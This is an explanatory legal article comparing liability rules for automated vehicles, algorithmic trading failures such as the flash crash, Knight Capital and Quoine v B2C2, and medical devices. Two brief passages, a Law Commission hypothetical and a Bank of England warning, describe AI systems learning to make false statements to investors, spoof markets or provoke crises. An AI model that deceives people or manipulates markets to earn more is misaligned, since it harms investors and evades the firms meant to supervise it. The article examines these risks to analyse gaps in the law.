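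In March 2018 a study group at the transport ministry recommended keeping this rule while automated and ordinary cars share the roads, so that victims would be paid quickly. The government adopted the recommendation the next month in its charter on automated driving, which was written for the period from about 2020 to 2025. The study group wanted insurers to recover money from manufacturers afterwards, and suggested data recorders to make that practical. If a car was hacked and its owner had done nothing wrong, it proposed paying victims from the state fund that already compensates victims of stolen and uninsured cars.

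No new liability rule had replaced the 1955 act when the period ended. Parliament amended traffic law in 2019 to let drivers hand over control under set conditions, and in 2022 to license driverless services, but neither amendment changed who must pay compensation. The stated end date did prompt a review by a Digital Agency expert group in 2024, which also left the operator's responsibility in place. The gap between insurer and manufacturer, which the 2018 study group had hoped to close with data, remains the harder problem.

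### The United Kingdom

Britain began with guidance, the Department for Transport's 2015 code of practice, which allowed tests on public roads without a special permit if the car was insured and a test driver took responsibility for it. The code had no statutory force, but the government expected courts to treat a breach as a sign of negligence.

Ordinary motor insurance covers what a driver owes to other people, so if an automated car drove itself into a wall, the person in the driving seat would have had to sue the manufacturer. In 2016 the government proposed making motorists insure against product liability as well. After consultation it chose a simpler scheme, which became part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, including the person in the driving seat, and can then claim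 against whoever was responsible. The insurer may refuse or reduce payment to an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart then spent more than three years reviewing the rest of the law. They judged the 2018 scheme adequate for the time being and concentrated on criminal responsibility. Their 2022 report recommended that a person in the driving seat should not be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised system is engaged. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted this and calls that person the "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge must still take over when the car signals and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the driving and faces fines or loss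 of authorisation if the car drives badly. It commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information.

The Commissions' first consultation paper, published eight months after the Tempe crash, cites the case when discussing automation complacency. This is a recorded influence, but a modest one. The Commissions also relied on a wider body of research on attention, and on the unfairness of prosecuting people for not watching a road they had been told they need not watch. The new immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's car was a prototype being tested and her job was to watch the road.

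The 2024 act is not yet fully in operation. In 2025 the government was aiming to complete this in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Until a car has authorisation, the older rules still apply and the human driver is responsible for it.

### Why Congress has not passed a statute

According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, the House of Representatives passed the first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a vote against it. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill, AV START, a month later. Both bills would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate bill stalled.

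Part of the reason was procedural. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018), the majority leader would bring a non-urgent bill to the floor only if every senator agreed in advance to limit debate. A few opponents could therefore block it, and five Democrats did. Reason reported that the Tempe crash made senators warier, but the opposition began earlier. The five had set out their objections in a letter dated 14 March 2018, four days before the crash killed Elaine Herzberg, and one of them, Dianne Feinstein, had said the previous December that she was "strongly opposed".

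The most persistent opponents were trial lawyers, who feared the bills would block injury claims. Both bills contained a savings clause, a provision preserving existing rights that a new law might otherwise displace. The Senate committee's version protected damages claims "subject to" the ban on state regulation of vehicle design, so a manufacturer could have argued that a jury verdict against its design was state regulation and therefore banned. The revised draft of December 2018 dropped that condition for common-law claims, which rest on judges' decisions. It still did not protect claims under state statutes that directly regulate an automated vehicle's design.

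Such wording matters because of the Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *Geier v. American Honda*. Federal law already provided that complying with a vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The court nevertheless threw out a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of restraints. A savings clause therefore does not protect an injury claim that a court finds would frustrate a federal purpose. So far there has been no federal automated-driving standard for injury claims to conflict with, but a statute requiring regulators to write one could change this.

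The other dispute was over forced arbitration. Companies' terms of service often require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Strengthening the Senate AV START Act and House SELF DRIVE Act*, a 2018 memorandum, praised both bills for preserving state claims but argued that arbitration could make that protection worthless. It backed an amendment by Senator Richard Blumenthal that would have allowed arbitration only if both sides agreed to it in writing after the dispute arose.

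The memorandum pointed to Uber's quick settlement with Herzberg's family, which is a weak example because a pedestrian who has accepted no terms can ordinarily sue. The objection is strong for passengers and owners, who may have accepted terms that require arbitration. Arbitration, like a settlement, also produces no public ruling.

The December 2018 draft partly addressed this concern by voiding arbitration clauses for death and injury claims, except where the vehicle complied with federal safety standards. The Eno Center for Transportation saw this exception as an incentive for manufacturers to support new standards. The exception may also have been broad, because an automated car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals could already meet the existing standards. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that trial lawyers first welcomed the revised wording but objected to other new sections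 after reading the whole bill. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

Rozen reports in *Self-Driving Car Bill Drafts Silent on Maker Accountability* that committee staff in the next Congress circulated 13 sections of a new bill, none of which mentioned arbitration, although Blumenthal and the House committee's chairman, Frank Pallone, both said they would oppose compulsory arbitration. Attempts to pass a bill in 2020 and 2021 also failed.

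### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a new draft bill in January 2026. It would require a manufacturer to compile a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its automated driving system is safe. The manufacturer would self-certify the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. In return, no state could stop the manufacturer from selling the vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley Austin, suggests that states might still be able to revoke the operating licence of a vehicle already in use, as California did with Cruise.

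In a letter published as National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), consumer and safety groups called the draft's savings clause ambiguous and objected that the draft did not prohibit forced arbitration. They also wanted it to define the manufacturer as the "driver", rather than the automated system, because nobody can ticket software or sue it for negligence.

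The version that went to a vote addressed some of these complaints. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) replaced the whole text and doesn't define the system as the driver. It lists state powers that would survive, including traffic laws, insurance and general consumer protection law. Under its savings clause, having a safety case and reporting crashes would not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The clause would preserve most injury claims, though it repeats the kind of wording that did not save the plaintiff's claim in *Geier*. It doesn't mention claims under state product liability statutes, and the substitute again omits arbitration.

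The bill would replace NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order for automated vehicles with a national database. It refers to the order by name, so this is a documented case of an interim rule influencing a proposed statute. Manufacturers would have at least 30 days to report a crash, while the order requires them to report serious crashes within days. States could no longer require their own crash reports from manufacturers, so after a crash like Cruise's, California would have to rely on what the company had told the federal government.

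On 10 February 2026 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full committee, according to the list of actions in The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) described it instead as a vote of the full committee. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Opponents objected to the bill's limits on states and to data reporting that some considered thin. By June the committee had not reached bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* by Peters, Fischer and Little of the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

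### Trucks, and a manufacturer with a driver's duties

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, came closer to what the consumer groups had asked for, but only for heavy vehicles. The five-year, $580 billion transport funding bill has a chapter on automated commercial vehicles, which are mainly vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds. The chapter would not cover most robotaxis, or an SUV like the one Uber was testing in Tempe.

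Under the bill, the manufacturer of a truck that can drive itself without human backup must "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver" in real-time driving. According to *A Brief Introduction to the BUILD America 250 Act*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, these duties apply when the system is driving in the conditions it was designed for, when it strays outside them, and when it should have brought the truck to a safe stop but failed to. If the last two situations were not covered, a manufacturer could escape the duties by arguing that its system should not have been driving at the time.

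Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* concludes that the bill would treat the manufacturer as the driver for liability purposes. That would displace the practice of looking for a human to blame. The rest of injury law would stay in place, including strict liability under state and federal law and existing common-law defences. A claimant could compare the truck with a careful human driver and would not have to show which line of code was defective. The bill would also codify NHTSA's 2021 reporting order for commercial vehicles, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order.

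Its effect on state rules is disputed. The office of Rep. Fong, the congressman behind the truck provisions, presents them as a federal framework that takes precedence over state laws requiring human drivers. Sidley reads them more narrowly, as extending the Department of Transportation's existing power to set aside stricter state rules that have no safety benefit, conflict with federal rules or unreasonably burden commerce. The department has rarely used that power, and someone would have to persuade it to act against each state rule. On the wording Sidley describes, the narrower reading is better.

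The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, compared with the 12–11 split over cars. The bill's narrow pre-emption and its money for roads probably helped. The full House has not voted on it. In September Congress instead extended the existing transport programmes until 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Democrats then won the House in the November elections. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) thought a vote before the new Congress unlikely and urged members to abandon the bill, mainly over its highway funding. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, has said that talks will not start from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). The truck provisions therefore have a reasonable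 chance of returning in 2027, though somebody will have to reintroduce them.

### Florida's attempt to limit manufacturers' liability

While these federal bills would mostly preserve injury claims, a Florida bill would have cut them back. Senator Tom Leek introduced SB 1616 in January 2026, five months after the Miami jury's verdict against Tesla in *Benavides*. According to LegiPlex's *Florida Senate Bill S1616* (2026), the manufacturer of an advanced driving system would have owed nothing unless the injured person proved a known manufacturing defect, a breach of federal safety standards, operation outside the conditions the system was designed for, or deliberate concealment of a defect. The proof would have had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The bill also restricted punitive damages.

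The plaintiffs in *Benavides* would have struggled under such a law. They complained about the car's design and warnings, not a manufacturing defect, and there was no federal standard for automated driving that the car could have breached. Their best chance would have been the exception for use outside the intended conditions, since the driver had engaged Autopilot on a road that, they argued, it was not designed for. Courts would have had to decide whether a driver's choice of road fell within that exception.

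The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *SB 1616*, 2026), so Florida's ordinary injury law still applies. Electrek notes that Leek can refile it next session and is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. Electrek expects the bill to return if the punitive damages against Tesla survive the appeal.

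## Who paid when trading algorithms went wrong, and which rules followed?

Trading algorithms set the timing, price and quantity of orders and send them to an exchange with little or no human involvement. Some firms use them to split one large order into many small ones, while others use them to trade thousands of times a day with the firm's own money.

The United States had no dedicated statute on algorithmic trading when the first large failures happened, so regulators and exchanges relied on general powers and exchange rulebooks. Exchanges could cancel trades, a remedy that doesn't exist for physical injuries, so who paid depended largely on which trades they cancelled.

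### The flash crash of May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. The contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The group could have sold them as a block or had its staff manage the sale. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the group instead used an algorithm that entered orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

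Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency trading firms, which hold contracts for seconds, bought from the fund and then sold to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described this spiral in joint findings released on 30 September 2010.

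The algorithm finished the sale in about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for an earlier sale of similar size. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover.

The fall had by then spread to shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, so there were hardly any buyers. Some trades went through at "stub quotes", prices such as a cent or $100,000 that market makers had posted to meet a duty to keep quoting and did not expect anyone to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent.

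After the market closed on the day of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade more than 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m., under existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

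Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40. Someone who then sold 100 shares at $15.90 got them back, but someone who sold 100 at $16.10 lost $2,390 against the earlier price and had no remedy, and the buyer kept the shares. Cancellation could also hurt careful traders. Anyone who bought at $15 and resold at $30 had the purchase cancelled but still had to deliver on the resale, which meant buying replacement shares at close to $40. Traders told the joint investigators that not knowing which trades would be cancelled made them less willing to trade in a crisis.

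Individual investors were among those who lost money. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell, usually at whatever price is available, once the price falls to a set level. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in September 2010 that more than $2 billion of these orders from individuals were triggered in the half hour around the crash. She estimated that the owners lost more than $200 million if the shares sold at 10% below their closing prices.

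People who lost money in the 2010 flash crash had nobody obvious to sue. The fund group had made a large and clumsy sale, but regulators did not accuse it of breaking any rule. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 criminal counts. According to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, just before the crash he had placed orders for thousands of E-mini contracts that he planned to cancel. This practice, known as spoofing, creates a false impression of how many people want to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year's home confinement in 2020. Economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash, and the regulators' joint findings don't mention him. Prosecutors could charge him because he meant to deceive other traders, whereas the fund's algorithm sold far more that afternoon but involved no deception.

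### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In September 2010 the exchanges replaced the improvised 60% threshold with published ones. When one event affected 20 or more stocks, the exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Less than two years later, they applied these rules to a mistake by Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

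The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight was updating its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

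Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code without retesting the old function. So when orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders were complete. From 212 small customer orders it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

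Staff had some chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally did not read them. After the market opened, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically stopped orders once the account exceeded it.

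Knight wanted the trades cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled them in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30% or more, and Schapiro would not support an exception for the rest. The SEC found that the price had moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the stocks in which Knight dominated trading, which may explain why so few qualified. Cancelling the other trades would have taken money from people who had traded with Knight in good faith, and it would have brought back the uncertainty that the exchanges had just tried to remove. Knight survived on $400 million from other financial firms, which received most of the company in return, so its existing shareholders bore much of the loss. By July 2013 it had merged with another trading firm, Getco.

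Similar rules produced an unfair result after the flash crash and a fair one after the Knight episode. In 2010, a strict price threshold for cancelling trades left losses with investors who had done nothing worse than use a stop-loss order, while in 2012 a stricter rulebook left them with the firm whose mistake had caused them. A price threshold works well when the party that wants its money back is also at fault.

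### The market access rule

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what the error had already cost it. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it in November 2010 under its general power over brokers.

Most investors have to send their orders to an exchange through a broker. The rule makes the broker responsible for every order that passes through its connection, including those from a customer's own algorithm. Automatic checks must block orders that are plainly erroneous, duplicate others, or would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

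The SEC found that Knight had "willfully" broken the rule although nobody at the firm intended to send those orders. The SEC explained in its order that in securities law the word means only that a person knows what he is doing, and he need not know that it breaks a rule. Knight broke the rule by having inadequate controls, and the SEC dated the violation from July 2011, when the rule began to apply, more than a year before the loss. A broker with poor controls is therefore in breach even if its algorithms never malfunction.

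The rule is nonetheless closer to negligence than to strict liability. Controls have to be "reasonably designed", so a broker that took sensible precautions could lose heavily through a bad algorithm without breaking the rule. Knight fell well short of that standard. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the event. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, and it had corrected that fault without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were robust.

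Laws that require a guilty state of mind are much harder to apply to an algorithm. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI system sends unchecked messages to investors and learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more money. In Britain it is a crime to induce an investment by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The company's employees did not know about the statements, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, meaning that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. That would be difficult if the system had performed well in testing, and the company might well escape conviction. If a rule like 15c3-5 covered such messages, a regulator would need to show only that the company had no adequate check on them.

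The SEC's approach does little for people who lost money, because a penalty punishes the broker without compensating them. The SEC's order records that Knight's trades gave some people worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and others better ones.

### When two programs make a contract

In Singapore, a similar breakdown led to a private lawsuit. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed around 98% of the market-making orders on it (standing offers to buy and sell that let other people trade). On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled.

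Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. Because so few orders were left on the exchange, Quoine's system wrongly flagged them as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Its programmer and director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be none, and had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades.

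Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal found for B2C2 in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Under Quoine's terms, filling an order was "irreversible". Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel a trade at an "aberrant value", as American exchanges do with clearly erroneous trades, but it had not given customers enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract. If it had, it might have avoided liability without any argument about what the programs' owners knew.

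Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made them by mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. Courts may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules were difficult to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the following morning.

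The majority looked at what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so B2C2's program could do only what Boonen had written. His knowledge mattered from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, so a firm that discovers an error and leaves its program running to profit from it would not be protected. The majority asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage. They decided that he hadn't. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and he had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work, which is not a mistake about a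 term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the contracts were not void, but he would have let Quoine set them aside, because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen had seen it himself, and at 6:15 the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and objected that under the majority's approach a programmer would have to know in advance that any trade at a given price could only come from a mistake, which is almost impossible to prove.

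The majority's best point is that both sides chose to trade through programs and did not bargain for a chance to review the results, so a judge who adds that chance afterwards is rewriting the deal. Mance's approach addresses the worry about certainty, because he would have allowed cancellation only where nobody had suffered from relying on the trades, as was true here. His result also matches normal practice on stock exchanges, where trades at 250 times the market rate would have been cancelled under both the 60% threshold used in 2010 and the 30% threshold applied to Knight. An exchange's threshold is still a better tool than his test, because traders can know it beforehand and get a decision within hours or days, whereas the final ruling in this case came almost three years after the trades.

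The court left the amount of damages for later. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because their price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. Mance pointed out that a loss of perhaps millions of dollars could fall on Quoine or on its two customers.

### How lawyers have used *Quoine*

The ruling doesn't bind English courts, but English lawyers soon began to rely on it. The Law Commission's *Smart contracts* summarises its 2021 advice to the government that existing law could support smart legal contracts, which a program performs automatically. *Smart contracts practical tips from the Law Commission's advice to government* (Castle, 2022) cites *Quoine* to support the view that one program can accept another's offer and bind both owners. The law firm Burges Salmon expected courts to look to the programmer where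 a program is deterministic. It understood the Commission to mean that smart contracts needed no new legislation for now, a position that the court's interim rule in *Quoine* helped to support.

Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticises the judges for deciding that the contracts formed when the programs were set in motion, and calls this "apparently nonsensical". The criticism seems misplaced, because the majority said that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. The majority looked back to the time of programming only to find out what Boonen knew.

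A more serious problem is that the majority's test assumes a deterministic program. If B2C2 had used a machine-learning model that arrived at the 10-bitcoin price by itself, there might have been no programmer whose thoughts about that price a court could examine. The trial judge acknowledged that the law would have to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that each step of a deterministic program goes back to a programmer's decision, whereas a learning system may produce different outputs from the same inputs. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test for such systems. It quotes the UK Supreme Court's 2018 remark that courts used to identifying the "governing mind" of a company would no doubt be able to do the same for robots,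 though the Supreme Court has not yet had to do so in a real case.

Cheong and Zou, two legal scholars writing in an Australian law journal, argue that contracts made by algorithms may produce unfair or exploitative results that existing remedies cannot correct. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting that expressly covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. An article that countries may choose to adopt bars a party from relying on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this. The article is closer to Mance's position than to the majority's, though the drafters may not have taken it from him. It would suit the contracts that AI agents now make for consumers, because a court could apply it without identifying a programmer.

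### From pilots and guidelines to permanent rules

U.S. regulators wanted to prevent absurd trades instead of cancelling them afterwards. *Flash Crash Anniversary* (2020), by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, lists two of the main measures. In November 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes by requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the current price. Price bands block trades too far from a stock's recent price.

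The SEC approved the price bands in May 2012 as a one-year pilot to replace simpler pauses that the exchanges had been testing since June 2010. For the largest companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The $40 share in the earlier example could no longer fall to $16 without a pause, so fewer investors should need their trades cancelled.

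The SEC extended the pilot repeatedly and made it permanent in April 2019, after substantial changes. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds whose prices had dropped much further than those of the shares they owned, and the exchanges then changed how trading restarts after a pause. The survival of one pilot is little evidence of whether pilots in general become permanent.

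The CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic trading but never adopted them. Regulation AT, proposed in November 2015, would have required algorithmic traders with direct access to futures exchanges to register, test their systems and put limits on their orders. It would also have let the agency inspect their source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regarded that code as their most valuable secret and fought the proposal hard. A narrower version in 2016 did not satisfy them. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal, and that December it adopted three broad principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must check all electronic orders before they can trade, and must report significant disruptions.

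These principles probably required little that the large exchanges weren't already doing. The five-second pause that ended the E-mini's fall in 2010 came from the Chicago exchange's own system, not from a CFTC rule. The main difference from the SEC's approach is that the CFTC's principles place the duty on the exchange, while the SEC's market access rule places it on the broker through which an algorithm trades. A futures trading firm that repeated Knight's error would be subject to exchange discipline and other general rules, but the CFTC has no rule as specific as the SEC's under which to fine it.

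Europe went further by passing legislation. In February 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines telling firms to test their trading algorithms before use and monitor them while they ran. National regulators had to follow the guidelines or explain why they did not. Germany passed a high-frequency trading act in 2013. It required such firms to have a licence and to label orders generated by algorithms, and it required exchanges to charge extra for excessive numbers of orders. The EU's 2014 markets directive (MiFID II) included an article on algorithmic trading, which applied from January 2018. It requires firms to have effective controls and to tell regulators that they use algorithms. Like the American rule, the directive makes a firm responsible for customers who trade through its connection.

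The dates make it unclear how far the directive codified the interim rules. The European Commission proposed it in October 2011, four months before ESMA published its guidelines, and Germany wrote its act while the EU was still negotiating. The similarities may come as much from a shared debate after the flash crash as from one text copying another. The German licence is better evidence that an interim rule lasted, since Germany kept it when it put the directive into national law. The rules on compensation changed least. The directive expects countries to have some mechanism for compensation but leaves the details to them, so an investor harmed by someone else's algorithm still depends on national rules about contract and negligence.

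### AI trading under the existing rules

Regulators have mostly treated AI trading as algorithmic trading. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines the details of orders with limited or no human intervention, which covers machine-learning models as well as fixed instructions. The EU's AI Act does not list trading systems as a high-risk use. In December 2024 the CFTC's staff reminded firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI, and in June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

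British regulators have also relied on existing rules while looking for gaps in them. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of trading firms' controls under rules inherited from the EU, and it has said it does not plan special rules for AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the FCA and the Treasury were both examining how existing frameworks will work as firms move from AI that assists decisions to AI that makes them under human oversight. A group of senior English lawyers and judges had just published its view of how private law applies to AI.

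The existing rules would work well against an AI model that sent millions of unwanted orders, as Knight's router did, because the broker's capital limit would block the orders regardless of how the model had produced them. The rules are weaker against a model that learns to manipulate prices with orders that each look normal. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without their managers intending or noticing it.

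That would be hard to prosecute under American law, which defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Prosecutors could show Sarao's intent, but a firm whose model had discovered spoofing by trial and error might honestly say that it had none, and prosecutors would have to rely on general rules about supervision. EU and British rules on market abuse suit this case better because regulators can treat trading as manipulation if it gives a false signal about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended.

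## Who answered for medical devices before and after the 1976 device law?

Before 1976, companies in the United States could sell most medical devices without approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed some devices as drugs, which did need approval, and injured patients sued manufacturers under state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 wrote the FDA's practice into law and overrode the states' own approval schemes. The act left most injury suits in place, but the Supreme Court later held that it blocks most claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Few AI devices have gone through that review, so patients harmed by an AI device can usually sue, though they often struggle to prove what went wrong in the software.

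### Devices treated as drugs

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let the government act against adulterated or falsely labelled devices once they were on sale, but only new drugs needed approval beforehand. The history recounted in *AMP Incorporated v. Gardner*, a 1968 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, suggests that this difference was almost accidental. Early drafts of the act counted devices as drugs. A senator objected that this would make a doctor's scales a drug, so the drafters gave devices their own definition. This made no difference at the time because the same rules applied to both. Then, in autumn 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed nearly 100 people. Congress added an approval requirement for new drugs, apparently without noticing that the distinction now mattered.

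AMP made a product for closing severed blood vessels during surgery, which surgeons usually did by tying a thread around the vessel by hand. AMP's applicator put a nylon loop around the vessel and locked it with a small nylon disk, and the loop and disk stayed in the patient. The FDA told AMP that it considered the product a new drug, and AMP asked a court to declare it a device.

The act defined a drug as any article intended to treat disease or to affect the structure of the body, but excluded devices, which it defined as "instruments, apparatus, and contrivances". The judges thought this wording allowed them to call the loop and disk a drug, and they did so because Congress had introduced approval to keep inadequately tested and possibly dangerous products off the market. The product needed approval because experts did not yet generally recognise it as safe and effective, so the judges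 did not have to decide whether it was safe. A surgeon who had tested it for AMP reported no adverse tissue reaction, while an FDA doctor wanted long-term studies because an implant's size and shape can affect whether it causes cancer.

A year later, in *United States v. An Article of Drug, BACTO-UNIDISK* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the word "drug" even more broadly. The product was a paper disc containing an antibiotic. Laboratory staff placed these discs on a sample of a patient's infection to see which antibiotic stopped it growing, so the discs never touched the patient. In 1960 the FDA began to require testing of every batch, after doctors and hospitals complained and a survey found the stated potency unreliable. In May 1962 the government seized a shipment that had not met this requirement. Two lower courts sided with the manufacturer, and the trial judge thought it "ridiculous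 and contrary to common sense" to call the disc a drug. The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and held that the disc was a drug.

The ruling makes sense as safety policy, because a bad disc could lead a doctor to choose an antibiotic that didn't work. Diagnostic software can also harm patients without touching them, by giving a doctor wrong information.

This stopgap, though, was slow and patchy. Nearly seven years passed between the seizure and the final ruling. Under the reasoning in *AMP*, an artificial heart valve could also have been a drug, yet valves and pacemakers went on sale without approval. Classing a device as a drug determined only whether a company could sell it, so a patient injured by the device still had to sue under state law.

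### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, made the limits of this arrangement obvious. The A. H. Robins company sold it as a device, so it needed no approval. About 2.2 million American women used it between 1970 and 1974. Many became pregnant anyway, and some developed serious infections. According to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a 1976 House of Representatives report linked the device to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by the middle of 1975, and to more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million in total by early 1976.

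Thousands more claims followed. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and the court-approved plan set aside about $2.5 billion for claimants, many of whom had used the device more than a decade earlier. The suits produced compensation, but they could not keep the Shield off the market in 1970, when nobody had yet been hurt.

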